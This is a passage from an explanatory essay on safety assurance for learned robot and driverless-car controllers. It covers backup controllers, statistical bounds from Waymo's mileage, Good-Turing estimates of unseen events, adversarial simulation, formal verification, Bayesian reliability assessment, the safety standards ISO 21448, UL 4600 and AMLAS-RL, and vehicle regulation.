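A second experiment put a simulated Unitree Go2 robot on rough ground with loose stones, obstacles and patches of ice. The policies trained for 4,500 episodes before a test in which the robot had to reach four waypoints.

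| Controller | Waypoints reached | Outcome | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL (safety built into the reward) | 0 | Fell | – | – |
| Phy-DRL (learned policy plus physics-based controller) | 1 | Collided | – | – |
| Runtime assurance with a fixed model | 2 | Fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex with a fixed model | 2 | Collided | – | – |
| Teacher alone | 4 | Succeeded | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
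| Real-DRL | 4 | Succeeded | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

The teacher, a physics-based controller, also succeeded without the student, so it was enough for safety. Learning made the robot about 18 per cent faster and 19 per cent more economical. Mao and colleagues say the two older backup designs failed because their fixed models did not adjust to the terrain. These results would be more convincing with success rates over repeated runs.

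### Does Real-DRL handle unknown unknowns?

Real-DRL makes a robot safer by handling many disturbances that nobody listed in advance. A kick, a dropped load and a patch of ice all change the robot's speed, height or tilt. The teacher controls those quantities, so it can respond without identifying the cause.

The designers still had to specify which effects would fire the trigger. A robot that walks steadily through a glass door, or steps on someone's hand, can stay within every limit on speed and height, so the trigger would not fire. In the rough-terrain test, a separate navigation module mapped the obstacles and planned a path around them. The teacher would not detect an obstacle missing from that map.

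The proof also requires h, the error in the physical model, to stay below its bound. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the error may exceed this bound in conditions such as a snow squall. They add a mechanism that estimates the error from the last step and corrects for it, assuming the error changes little between steps. They model an unknown unknown as a random disturbance with changing probabilities but fixed upper and lower bounds. They exclude unbounded disturbances, such as earthquakes.

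Even within these limits, the published settings do not satisfy the theorem for either four-legged robot. The teacher's guarantee holds only in a zone around its goal, and the robot must start inside that zone. Measured as a share of the safety limits, the zone extends 0.3 from the goal, but with the settings given for the teacher, the real robot starts 0.42 away and the simulated one 0.51. An alternative η of 0.3 listed for the real robot meets this condition but violates another, on the size of the model error. The settings for a third experiment, in which a cart balances a pole, satisfy both conditions. The robot settings may be misprints.

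The researchers chose the kicks and dropped loads, and the safe set described the harm they could do, so these were not unanticipated events either, even though the student had not encountered them before. Real-DRL is good evidence that a controller can survive unfamiliar events when the safe set describes the physical harm they could cause. It offers no protection against a harm that is missing from the safe set.

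### Stopping, pulling over and learned recovery

Once a monitor has detected a problem, the system needs something safe to do. A slow delivery robot can usually stop. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over, a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site, and fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, could circle on separate paths until people intervene. A walking robot may fall if it stops mid-stride, which is one reason the Real-DRL teacher keeps it moving.

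Stopping is dangerous where other people do not expect it. Suppose a driverless car stops in a motorway lane in fog, and a driver behind it is travelling at 120 kilometres an hour and can see 100 metres ahead. She travels half that distance in the 1.5 seconds she takes to react. If she then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, she hits the car at about 81 kilometres an hour. Stopping on a level crossing or in front of a fire station can be just as dangerous.

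Pulling over avoids some of this, but it requires the car to keep driving for a while. Slowing from 100 kilometres an hour at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes about 14 seconds and 190 metres. During that time, the car needs to find the edge of the road and check for cyclists, possibly with the same sensors and perception software that have just failed. A backup can therefore share the fault that triggered the switch. Pulling over can also be the wrong response, as in the Cruise collision, when a car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

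The alternative may also be a learned behaviour. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) start with an existing driving policy and estimate its feasible set, the states from which it would never crash. They then look for recoverable states, which lie outside this set but from which different actions could bring the car safely back into it. In those states, a second network adds corrections to the policy's actions until the car returns to the feasible set. Reinforcement learning trains this network to bring the car back as quickly as possible. In simulations of 1,708 nuPlan scenes, this reduced safety incidents by 48 per cent.

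Guan and Li guarantee safety after any "recoverable" disturbance, meaning one that leaves the car in a feasible or recoverable state. In effect, the guarantee is that the car will return safely whenever a safe way back exists, but it doesn't specify which events leave one. The system also uses neural networks to estimate which states are feasible and which are recoverable, so it may misjudge an unfamiliar state as one the original policy can handle.

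### Remote help and the time a handover takes

A person can often understand a scene that no fallback covers, such as the traffic lights on the trailer. But a handover works only if the system detects the problem and switches control, and the person responds, before the event causes harm.

If a remote helper needs ten seconds to receive the video, understand it and answer, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 139 metres before the answer arrives. The alarm in the CARLA tests came 1.4 seconds before impact, far too late for a remote helper to respond. Remote help therefore suits a car that has already stopped or can safely wait, and the car has to reach that state by itself.

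Helpers also make mistakes, as one of Waymo's remote assistants did. They can be overwhelmed when many cars request help at once, as happened during the San Francisco power failure. False alarms also take up their time. With the low threshold in the earlier example, helpers would answer more than 600 calls a day, about six of which would be real.

### Learning after the event

A system that survives an unfamiliar event could learn to handle the next one. In *RAPid-Learn*, Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) measured how long this takes in a simple world inspired by the game Minecraft. Their agent follows a plan to gather wood and rubber and craft a pogo stick. The researchers then change the rules, for example by setting the crafting table on fire, so the agent has to spray it with water before using it.

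The agent detects the change when a step in its plan does not have the expected effect. It keeps the rest of the plan and uses reinforcement learning only to find a way past the failed step. Across five sets of changes, learning this took between about 1,300 and 37,000 actions on average. Two methods that retrained an existing policy for the whole task took between 69,000 and 808,000, and neither learned to handle the hardest change. After learning, the agents that combined planning with learning succeeded in 84 to 99 per cent of attempts.

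At ten decisions a second, 1,300 actions take about two minutes, 37,000 take an hour, and 808,000 take more than 22 hours. This would be quick enough for a warehouse robot that found a door had changed, but a car would spend the time repeatedly encountering the same dangerous event. The test world also lets the agent start again after a mistake, and the changes stop it from finishing its task but do no damage.

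Phan and colleagues avoid some of this danger by retraining the policy while the backup is in control. The policy still proposes actions, a simulation predicts the result of each, and the policy loses reward for any that would take the system out of the recoverable region.

The researchers tested the effect of this penalty by training policies on a simulated pendulum. In one version, the backup replaced every unsafe action, and the policy learned only from the replacements. In another, the policy received a penalty for its own unsafe proposals. When tested from 1,000 starting positions, the policies trained on replacements proposed an unsafe action every time, while those trained with penalties never did. A policy may keep making errors if it never experiences their consequences. However, the penalties come from a simulation, so the method cannot teach the policy about an event that the simulation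 leaves out.

### Why learning in service complicates assurance

Suppose engineers test a driving policy on 10,000 simulated junctions, and it then learns from an encounter with a fallen power line. Updating a network's weights can change its behaviour everywhere, including at unrelated junctions, so the old results no longer show how the new policy will drive. If 1,000 cars each learn from their own experience, the company has 1,000 policies to assess. Mehmood and colleagues note that classical verification methods are poorly suited to systems that learn in the field.

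One remedy is to limit what the update can change. Guan and Li freeze the original policy and turn on the additional network only in recoverable states, so the car drives exactly as before everywhere else. Engineers have less to retest, although they still have to check that the corrections switch on in the right places. A Simplex system can allow any change to the policy, because its safety case rests on the monitor and backup, which stay the same. This works only for the harms that the monitor covers. A monitor that checks only braking distance will not detect that an updated policy has begun to cut in at roundabouts or ignore school buses.

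A company can also collect recordings from its fleet, retrain the policy in a simulator, and test the new version before sending it to every car. This keeps untested policies off the road and lets recordings from one car help protect all the others. The process takes days or weeks, during which the fleet either keeps driving with the old policy or avoids places where the event might happen again.

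## How far testing can bound the risk from events never seen

Before a company sends a new version of its policy to every car, it needs some idea of how dangerous that version could still be. Simulated tests cover only the events that somebody described, but a fatal crash on a real road goes on the record whatever caused it. A long enough record of real driving therefore puts an upper bound on the rate of deaths from all causes together, including causes nobody has thought of.

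### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of such a clean record is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound on λ is the rate at which this chance would be only 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a robot arm has handled 300 glasses without breaking one, the statistical rule of three lets its owner claim with 95 per cent confidence that it breaks fewer than 1 in 100.

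The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025. A fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show that its death rate is no higher. The distance grows as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives an early estimate of 0.99 for the first three months of 2026, which would require 303 million miles.

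Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, published the first widely cited calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated a required distance of 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover it. They estimated that showing a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars, because engineers would then have to tell two similar rates apart.

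How practical it is to prove a car's safety by test driving depends on how safe the car really is. If its true death rate is 20 per cent below the national rate, it has only a 9 per cent chance of covering 273 million miles without a death. If its rate is 90 per cent lower, the chance is 74 per cent. Companies can therefore afford a large enough fleet to prove a car's safety if its death rate is far below the national rate, but not if it is only slightly below.

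### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation above. The rule of three doesn't apply directly because people have died in crashes involving its cars. L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes, two of which happened within those miles. One of those two was a collision in San Francisco between an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles. In the other, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo and landed in the road. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three.

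With two events instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the upper bound is about 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Leaving out crashes that were not the car's fault would bring the count back to zero, but the national rate includes every death, so a fair comparison would also have to leave out human drivers' crashes that were not their fault. The units also differ, because a two-car crash that kills one person counts as one death in the national rate but as a fatal crash for each car. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to assess deaths separately.

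Waymo has plenty of data on less severe harms. The table compares its crashes with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are approximate, and those in the first three rows were calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
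| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance alone would not explain the gap between three and 58. The 95 per cent upper bound for three observed events is about eight, a seventh of 58. Missing police reports are a larger worry. Waymo uses them to judge severity and marks a crash as "unknown" when it cannot get the report in time, and a few such cases could change a count of three considerably.

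These are the company's own figures. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Rise of the machines*. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The researchers read each crash report and judged whether a person would have called the police. Results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where there was little data. The study limits its conclusions to the driverless vehicles it covered. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

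Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the comparison sets new cars with expensive sensors against an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo can partly answer this with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90 per cent fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021. The criticism matters less to pedestrians, who are safer either way, than to someone asking how well the software handles unexpected events.

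There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on ordinary city streets in five metropolitan areas. That record includes any unanticipated events the cars met. It doesn't cover motorways, which the comparison excludes, or snow, which the five areas get very little of.

The table also covers only crashes. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after the company's cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, so the table would omit them even if it included freeways. It would also omit a car that passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

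For events that strike a whole city at once, experience should be measured in years of service in each city, because adding cars there adds miles without making such events happen sooner. According to IIHS, Waymo's driverless service began in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. By mid-2026, service in the four cities totaled about 15 years. If none of them had a major earthquake in that time, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as one every five years in each city.

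### Estimating how many kinds of event are still unseen

A company can also learn something from the variety of events its cars have met. The method comes from Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet on record:

chance of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / total number of events

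Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 40 of them are each the only one of their type. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new type is about 40 / 10,000, or 0.4 per cent.

The reason is that each of the 40 events whose type occurred only once would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. If events arrive in random order, the next event is about as likely to be of a new type as an event picked at random from the record is to be one of those 40.

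If the cars record an unusual event every 1,000 miles and 0.4 per cent of those events are of a new type, they meet one new type every 250,000 miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would meet about eight new types a week. This rate is useful to know, particularly because under ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, developers should reduce the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*).

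The estimate assumes that conditions are stable and that events are roughly independent. If scooters arrive or the fleet moves to a snowy city, the old record no longer describes what the cars will encounter. A power failure that darkens a thousand traffic lights in an evening would add a thousand events of one type. This would lower the estimate even though the cars had learned nothing about other kinds of surprises.

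The formula also requires agreement on what counts as a type of event. One engineer might file a sofa, a hay bale and a mattress under "object in lane", as one type seen three times, while another files them as three types seen once each. Both can apply the formula correctly and get different answers. For a safety decision, it makes sense to group events by the response the car needs to make, but that requires knowing the right response. The events must also be recorded, and if a car classifies a school bus as a parked lorry, nothing prompts it to log an unusual event.

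The formula does not measure severity. The next new type of event might be a mural of a road or a person lying under the car. A company could look at how often new types caused harm when its cars first encountered them. If that happened in 1 per cent of cases, the chance that the next event would be both new and harmful would be 1 per cent of 0.4 per cent, or 4 in 100,000. This assumes that unseen types are no worse than those already seen, which there is little reason to expect, because rarer events may well include the worst ones.

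### Fixing surprises one at a time

Companies usually fix a problem after their cars encounter it. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman argues that this may achieve very little, because most surprises may be of kinds that occur only once. Such surprises form a heavy tail, meaning that rare kinds of event together account for much of the total.

The risk that remains after testing can depend heavily on how many kinds of surprise there are. Suppose that in each of two cities, a car meets a surprise every 10,000 miles on average. The first city has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles, while the second has a million kinds, each occurring once per 10 billion miles. In each city, the fleet drives 10 million miles and meets about 1,000 surprises, and engineers fix how the cars handle every kind seen.

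In the first city, the fleet has met each kind of surprise about ten times, and almost nothing is left to fix. In the second, nearly all of the 1,000 surprises were different, so fixing them removes about 1,000 kinds out of a million and lowers the rate of surprises by 0.1 per cent. The engineers could not tell which city they were in from the total number of surprises alone, but they could from the Good-Turing estimate, which is almost zero in the first city and almost 100 per cent in the second.

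Real streets presumably lie in between. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision. According to The Straits Times, the car was obeying a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer. It seems very unlikely that anyone had listed this situation in advance. A fix that applied only to officers who disappear from view might never be needed again.

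Koopman's argument is strongest against narrow fixes. If the engineers in the second city find one response that works for half a million kinds of surprise, such as slowing down for any solid object, they halve the rate. People who expect broad training to cover most surprises are in effect relying on fixes to generalise in this way. The argument doesn't refute them, but it means a long list of repaired problems is weak evidence of safety unless someone also shows that the repairs work on problems outside the list.

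### Looking for failures on purpose

Waiting for rare events is slow, so engineers also search for them in simulation. One approach is to train a second policy that is rewarded for making the system under test fail. Huck and colleagues did this with a robot that carries parts round a car factory. The robot's controller predicted where people would walk, and in some tests laser scanners also stopped the robot when something came close. The second policy controlled a simulated worker and was trained with PPO to find ways of walking that led to a collision. To keep the results meaningful, the researchers ignored cases where the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

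In 24 of 27 comparisons, the learner found more collisions than a worker who moved at random without walking into walls. In one case, it had learned to approach through a gap between the areas covered by the laser scanners, which is the kind of design flaw a test should expose.

The learner caused more collisions than random movement did, but not many more kinds of collision. The researchers defined nine types, and across nine test settings the learner found more types than random movement in four and fewer in one. The learner did best when it received a single reward for the most dangerous moment of each attempt. When it was instead rewarded throughout the attempt for being close to the moving robot, it beat random movement in only 19 of the 27 comparisons. Such rewards can lead a learner to collect points for near misses instead of looking for a crash.

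A search like this finds failures but does not show how often they would happen in real life. Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this problem in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Their method makes dangerous behaviour by other drivers much more common in the test, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in half of those cases. The true rate is one crash in 200,000 encounters, so engineers would need about 20 million ordinary encounters to see 100 crashes. If the simulator makes the dangerous move once in ten encounters, 2,000 are enough. Because the move is now 10,000 times as common as in reality, each crash counts as only a ten-thousandth of a crash:

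100 / 2,000 × 1 / 10,000 = 1 / 200,000

The difficult part is deciding which car should do what, and when. Reinforcement learning can work this out, but it learns nothing about crashes from the uneventful moments that make up nearly all driving. Feng and colleagues developed a method they call dense, because it removes those moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car in virtual traffic on two test tracks. They reported that the method measured crash rates between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. At a speed-up of 10,000, the 273 million miles in the death-rate calculation would shrink to 27,300.

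In *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng argue that the scarcity of critical events makes it harder to train autonomous vehicles as well as to test them. *TeraSim* (2025), from some of the same researchers, describes an open-source traffic simulator meant to widen the range of dangers tested by uncovering "unknown unsafe events", including ones that involve stationary hazards.

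The "unknown" failures that a search can find come from unforeseen combinations of objects and movements that programmers have already described, such as a van cutting in just as a cyclist swerves. In the factory, the simulated worker could only turn and walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, so no search could make the worker crouch behind a pallet, drop a box or swing a ladder round. For the same reason, the 27,300 miles would replace 273 million only for crashes that the traffic model can produce. The correction also needs the real frequency of each dangerous move. If the model makes cutting in ten times too rare, the estimated crash rate from cutting in will be ten times too low. The long distance between incidents in Gigaflow's endurance test has the same limits, because it was measured among simulated drivers.

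### What a proof about a policy covers

Tests and searches try a finite number of cases, while formal verification proves mathematically that a statement holds for every input in a stated range. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied it to neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They proved, for example, that when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, one network advises a strong right turn for every combination of distance, angle and speed in a specified range.

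A much smaller example shows what such a proof involves. Suppose a policy receives the car's speed v and the gap d to the object ahead, and brakes at

b = max(0, 0.5v − 0.2d) metres per second squared

A controller sets its braking to 0.5 × speed − 0.2 × gap. An engineer wants to prove that it brakes at 4 or more whenever the speed is between 12 and 15 metres per second and the gap is 10 metres or less. The braking is weakest at the lowest speed and the longest gap, where it is 0.5 × 12 − 0.2 × 10 = 4, so the statement holds for every case in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody will test.

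The car still hits the object. Braking at 4 m/s² from 12 metres per second takes 12² / (2 × 4) = 18 metres, and the object is only 10 metres away. The proof covered only the network's output, but avoiding a collision also depends on how the car and the object move. To prove that the car never collides, engineers must combine the network with equations for both motions, start from a set of allowed positions and speeds, and compute every state the car could reach. That proof holds only where the equations are accurate. If they assume dry asphalt and a stationary object, it does not apply to ice or to an object that rolls towards the car.

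A proof also does not cover anything missing from the policy's inputs. Engineers could prove that the policy that receives a school bus as a box passes every stationary box with a metre and a half of clearance. The proof would be correct, but the car would still pass the bus while children were getting off.

Larger networks are also harder to verify. Each unit in a common kind of network is either on or off, so the aircraft networks, with 300 such units each, allow 2^300 combinations. Verification programs rule out most of these without checking them individually, but the work can still grow very quickly as the network gets larger. Huck and colleagues give this growth as one reason to test complex systems in simulation instead. Camera images pose a more basic difficulty because nobody can write a formula for the set of all images that contain a cyclist. Proofs about networks that process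 such images therefore usually cover only small changes to one particular image.

Verification is still useful because it can rule out failures at unusual combinations of speed and distance that random testing would miss, and unanticipated combinations of familiar quantities do cause accidents.

### When the policy changes

All this evidence is about one version of the policy. A company that retrains its policy every few weeks has little time to observe each version. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and a version stays in use for eight weeks, it covers 16 million miles. If no one is killed in those miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, 17 times the national rate.

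Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It points out that researchers have long done the same for other safety systems, even across manufacturers, and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total because the fleet is growing. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's effect on road safety so far, but it gives less assurance about the next release, which may have lost some ability that earlier ones had.

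A change made for safety also needs its own evidence. In late 2025, Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times reports that federal investigators are examining whether the update failed, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

A new version of a driving policy usually has much in common with the old one, so discarding all earlier evidence at every update would be too strict. Bayesian statistics can combine evidence from both versions. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises it as miles accumulate. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior for a driving policy. In conservative Bayesian methods, the assessor provides only a single statement they can defend, and the analysis uses the most pessimistic prior consistent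 with it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this approach to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

Suppose the assessor is confident, with probability θ, that the death rate is no higher than some very good rate ε. She wants to know whether it is at least below the human rate p. The most pessimistic prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and all the rest just above p. After n miles without a death, her confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

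θe^(−εn) / [ θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn) ]

Suppose an assessor must show that a vehicle's death rate is at most p, which is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Let θ be her confidence, before release, that the rate is at most ε, a tenth of p. If θ is 90 per cent, she reaches 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most p after about 75 million miles without a death. If θ is only 50 per cent, she needs 297 million, which is more than the rule of three requires. Good evidence from before release can therefore reduce the driving needed by some 200 million miles. But most of that evidence comes from events listed in advance, and an assessor who has not allowed for unlisted ones will set θ too high.

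The same caution applies to using an old version's record as evidence for a new one. If the assessor is 95 per cent confident that the old version met the target and 98 per cent confident that the new one is no worse, she can be at least 93 per cent confident that the new one meets it before it has driven a mile, because her doubts of 5 and 2 per cent add up to 7. The 98 per cent figure is the one to question, because retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations nobody tested.

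*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that an assessor should not simply reuse the old version's prior for the new version, because this can make the assessment too optimistic even if the new version is certainly better.

Suppose the old version is equally likely to never fail or to fail ten times per million miles. The new version is equally likely to never fail or to fail once per million miles, so it is at least as good in both cases. It then drives a million miles without a failure. An assessor using the old prior would conclude that the new version is almost certainly perfect, because a rate of ten failures per million miles would produce such a record less than once in 20,000 tries. But the engineers have made the fault rarer and therefore harder to detect. A rate of one failure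 per million miles would produce the same record 37 per cent of the time, so there is still a 27 per cent chance that the new version has the fault.

A company can, and should, run every simulated scenario it has written against each new version of its software, which can be done overnight. But it has to accumulate road miles again from zero for each version, and those miles also include events nobody described in a scenario.

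## Safety cases, standards and monitoring after release

A new version of a driving policy starts with no road miles, so a company has to rely mostly on other evidence when deciding whether to release it. The company presents that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several standards describe what the argument should contain, including how it should address events that nobody can list in advance.

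### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part of a car works as designed, such as when the camera works but its network follows a photograph of a road printed on a wall. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers failures such as a broken brake. ISO 21448 sorts driving situations into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

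| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | An oncoming car turns across the junction, and the car gives way | A sofa lies in the lane, and the car stops as it would for any solid object |
| Hazardous | A child may run out from behind a van, and tests show that the car passes vans too fast | A trailer carries traffic lights, and the car obeys them |

Developers first describe what the car should do and where. They look for weaknesses in the design and for conditions that could expose them, such as low sun in a camera. When they find a hazardous situation, they change the design or narrow the operational design domain, then test again until the situation counts as known and safe. Meanwhile, random simulation and test drives reveal situations they had not anticipated. Each hazard found this way leaves fewer unknown ones, and the developers can then work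 on it. They release the car when the remaining risk meets a criterion set in advance, and keep looking for new hazards afterwards.

Nobody can measure the unknown hazardous area directly. If a team finds 50 new hazards in one year and five in the next, few may remain, or the team's tests may have stopped producing anything new. A software update can also enlarge this area by turning a scene that the car used to handle into a hazard nobody knows about. Waymo's cars had this problem with school buses in 2025.

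### UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and the York method

UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, applies to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Philip Koopman, who made the heavy-tail argument about surprises, led its drafting. The standard requires a safety case and an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark and no minimum number of test miles. A safety case must address each topic in the standard's long lists or explain why it does not apply. The lists include hazards that earlier teams overlooked, so later teams can learn of them.

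UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass at most one school bus per million encounters. If they pass three in the first 100,000, the claim is almost certainly false, since a fleet that met it would have less than a 1 in 6,000 chance of passing that many. The company then has to correct the safety case, whatever the cause. An indicator can therefore reveal an unanticipated event if the event affects something the company measures.

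ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It requires developers to turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the learned component, justify the training data and analyse how the component could err. They also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and monitor the component in use.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a six-stage method for producing such arguments. The stages are scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment, and each ends with a written argument and the evidence for it. The method suits networks that learn from labelled examples, where an engineer can compare each output with the right answer.

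*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts the York method to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL. Whether a steering command is safe depends on what happens next, so its requirements concern sequences of actions. A reinforcement learner generates its own data as it practises, so the data stage produces three plans instead of a dataset. Developers write one plan for training and another for their own tests. A separate team writes the third, for verification, and keeps it from the developers. The simulator has to meet the York method's standards for datasets, including adequate coverage of the place where the system will work.

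### A worked example of AMLAS-RL

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in zones that might damage the goods.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
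| Average steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 on a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' 1,000 trials and the verification team's 500 random trials. It then failed two requirements in 250 trials that began 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the training and test plans after such a failure, so the method stopped a release, as intended.

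Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they look. A score of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true success rate of 57 per cent. The requirement also limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the test results include only the average. A vehicle that spent 31 steps in unsafe zones on half its missions and none on the others would average 15.5 and seem to pass.

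The team also used a program to check whether a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle met the requirements. The codes for a collision and for reaching the goal are swapped in the published formulas, which as written require the vehicle to crash on at least 60 per cent of missions. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results fit the intended meaning, but a program of this kind would not detect that a requirement was wrong.

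AMLAS-RL, like the original method, assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, which must be justified elsewhere in the safety case. It therefore does not solve the problem of missing hazards. If nobody had written a requirement about school buses, engineers could complete all six stages for a policy that receives every school bus as a plain box.

### A short safety case for a driving policy

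Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars with a learned policy on mapped streets, in daylight, below 50 kilometres an hour. A much shortened safety case might make five claims.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The car handles every listed event acceptably | Tests on those events, some of them hidden from the developers |
| The tests resemble the street closely enough | Comparisons of simulated and real drives |
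| A filter and a backup controller prevent collisions when the policy errs | Proofs, plus measurements of grip, delays and detection |
| Events that nobody listed will seldom cause harm | **A judgement**, informed by earlier versions' records and by tests on invented surprises |
| The company will notice new failures and act before many more occur | A monitoring plan and a manager with the power to restrict service |

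The company can gather some evidence for the judgement about unlisted events. A separate team could invent 200 strange scenes and test the car on them. If the car coped with 190, that would suggest a failure rate of about 5 per cent on surprises this team can imagine. An assessor would still have to decide whether surprises nobody imagined are similar enough for the result to apply to them.

An assessor has more reason to expect the car to handle unanticipated events if it got through the 190 test scenes with a few general responses, such as slowing for anything solid, than if each success depended on a cue from training, such as a traffic cone. Two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the car will handle such events, and so about whether to release it.

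### What the law requires

Lawmakers also have to decide what to ask of a company about events it did not foresee. The table gives the main rules in simplified form.

| Rules | Standard of safety | Incidents | Software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for motorway driving with a driver on standby | The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable | The manufacturer reports critical incidents to the approval authority | Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer needs an approved update process and returns to the authority if a change affects the approval |
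| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | No unreasonable risk, and a safe response to reasonably foreseeable critical situations | The manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports safety-relevant events | As under the UN rules |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with full rules planned for 2027 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Companies supply safety data, and state inspectors investigate | The vehicle must keep meeting the test, and the government can suspend its authorisation |
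| US federal law | No defect that poses an unreasonable risk | Companies report crashes | No prior approval, but a company must file a recall when it fixes a safety defect |

A wider UN regulation for automated driving, drafted in full by January 2026, adds a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. None of these rules specifies how a car should respond to an event nobody foresaw. The UN and EU rules partly limit the duty to foreseeable situations. The British standard, which compares the car with a careful driver, is more demanding, because such a driver would recognise that traffic lights carried on a trailer are cargo.

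American regulators mostly act after release. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve vehicle systems in advance and that manufacturers certify their own vehicles (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Some states, including California, also require a permit. The federal reporting order covers crashes, so it does not require a company to report a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation because of media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025).

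### Waymo and the school buses

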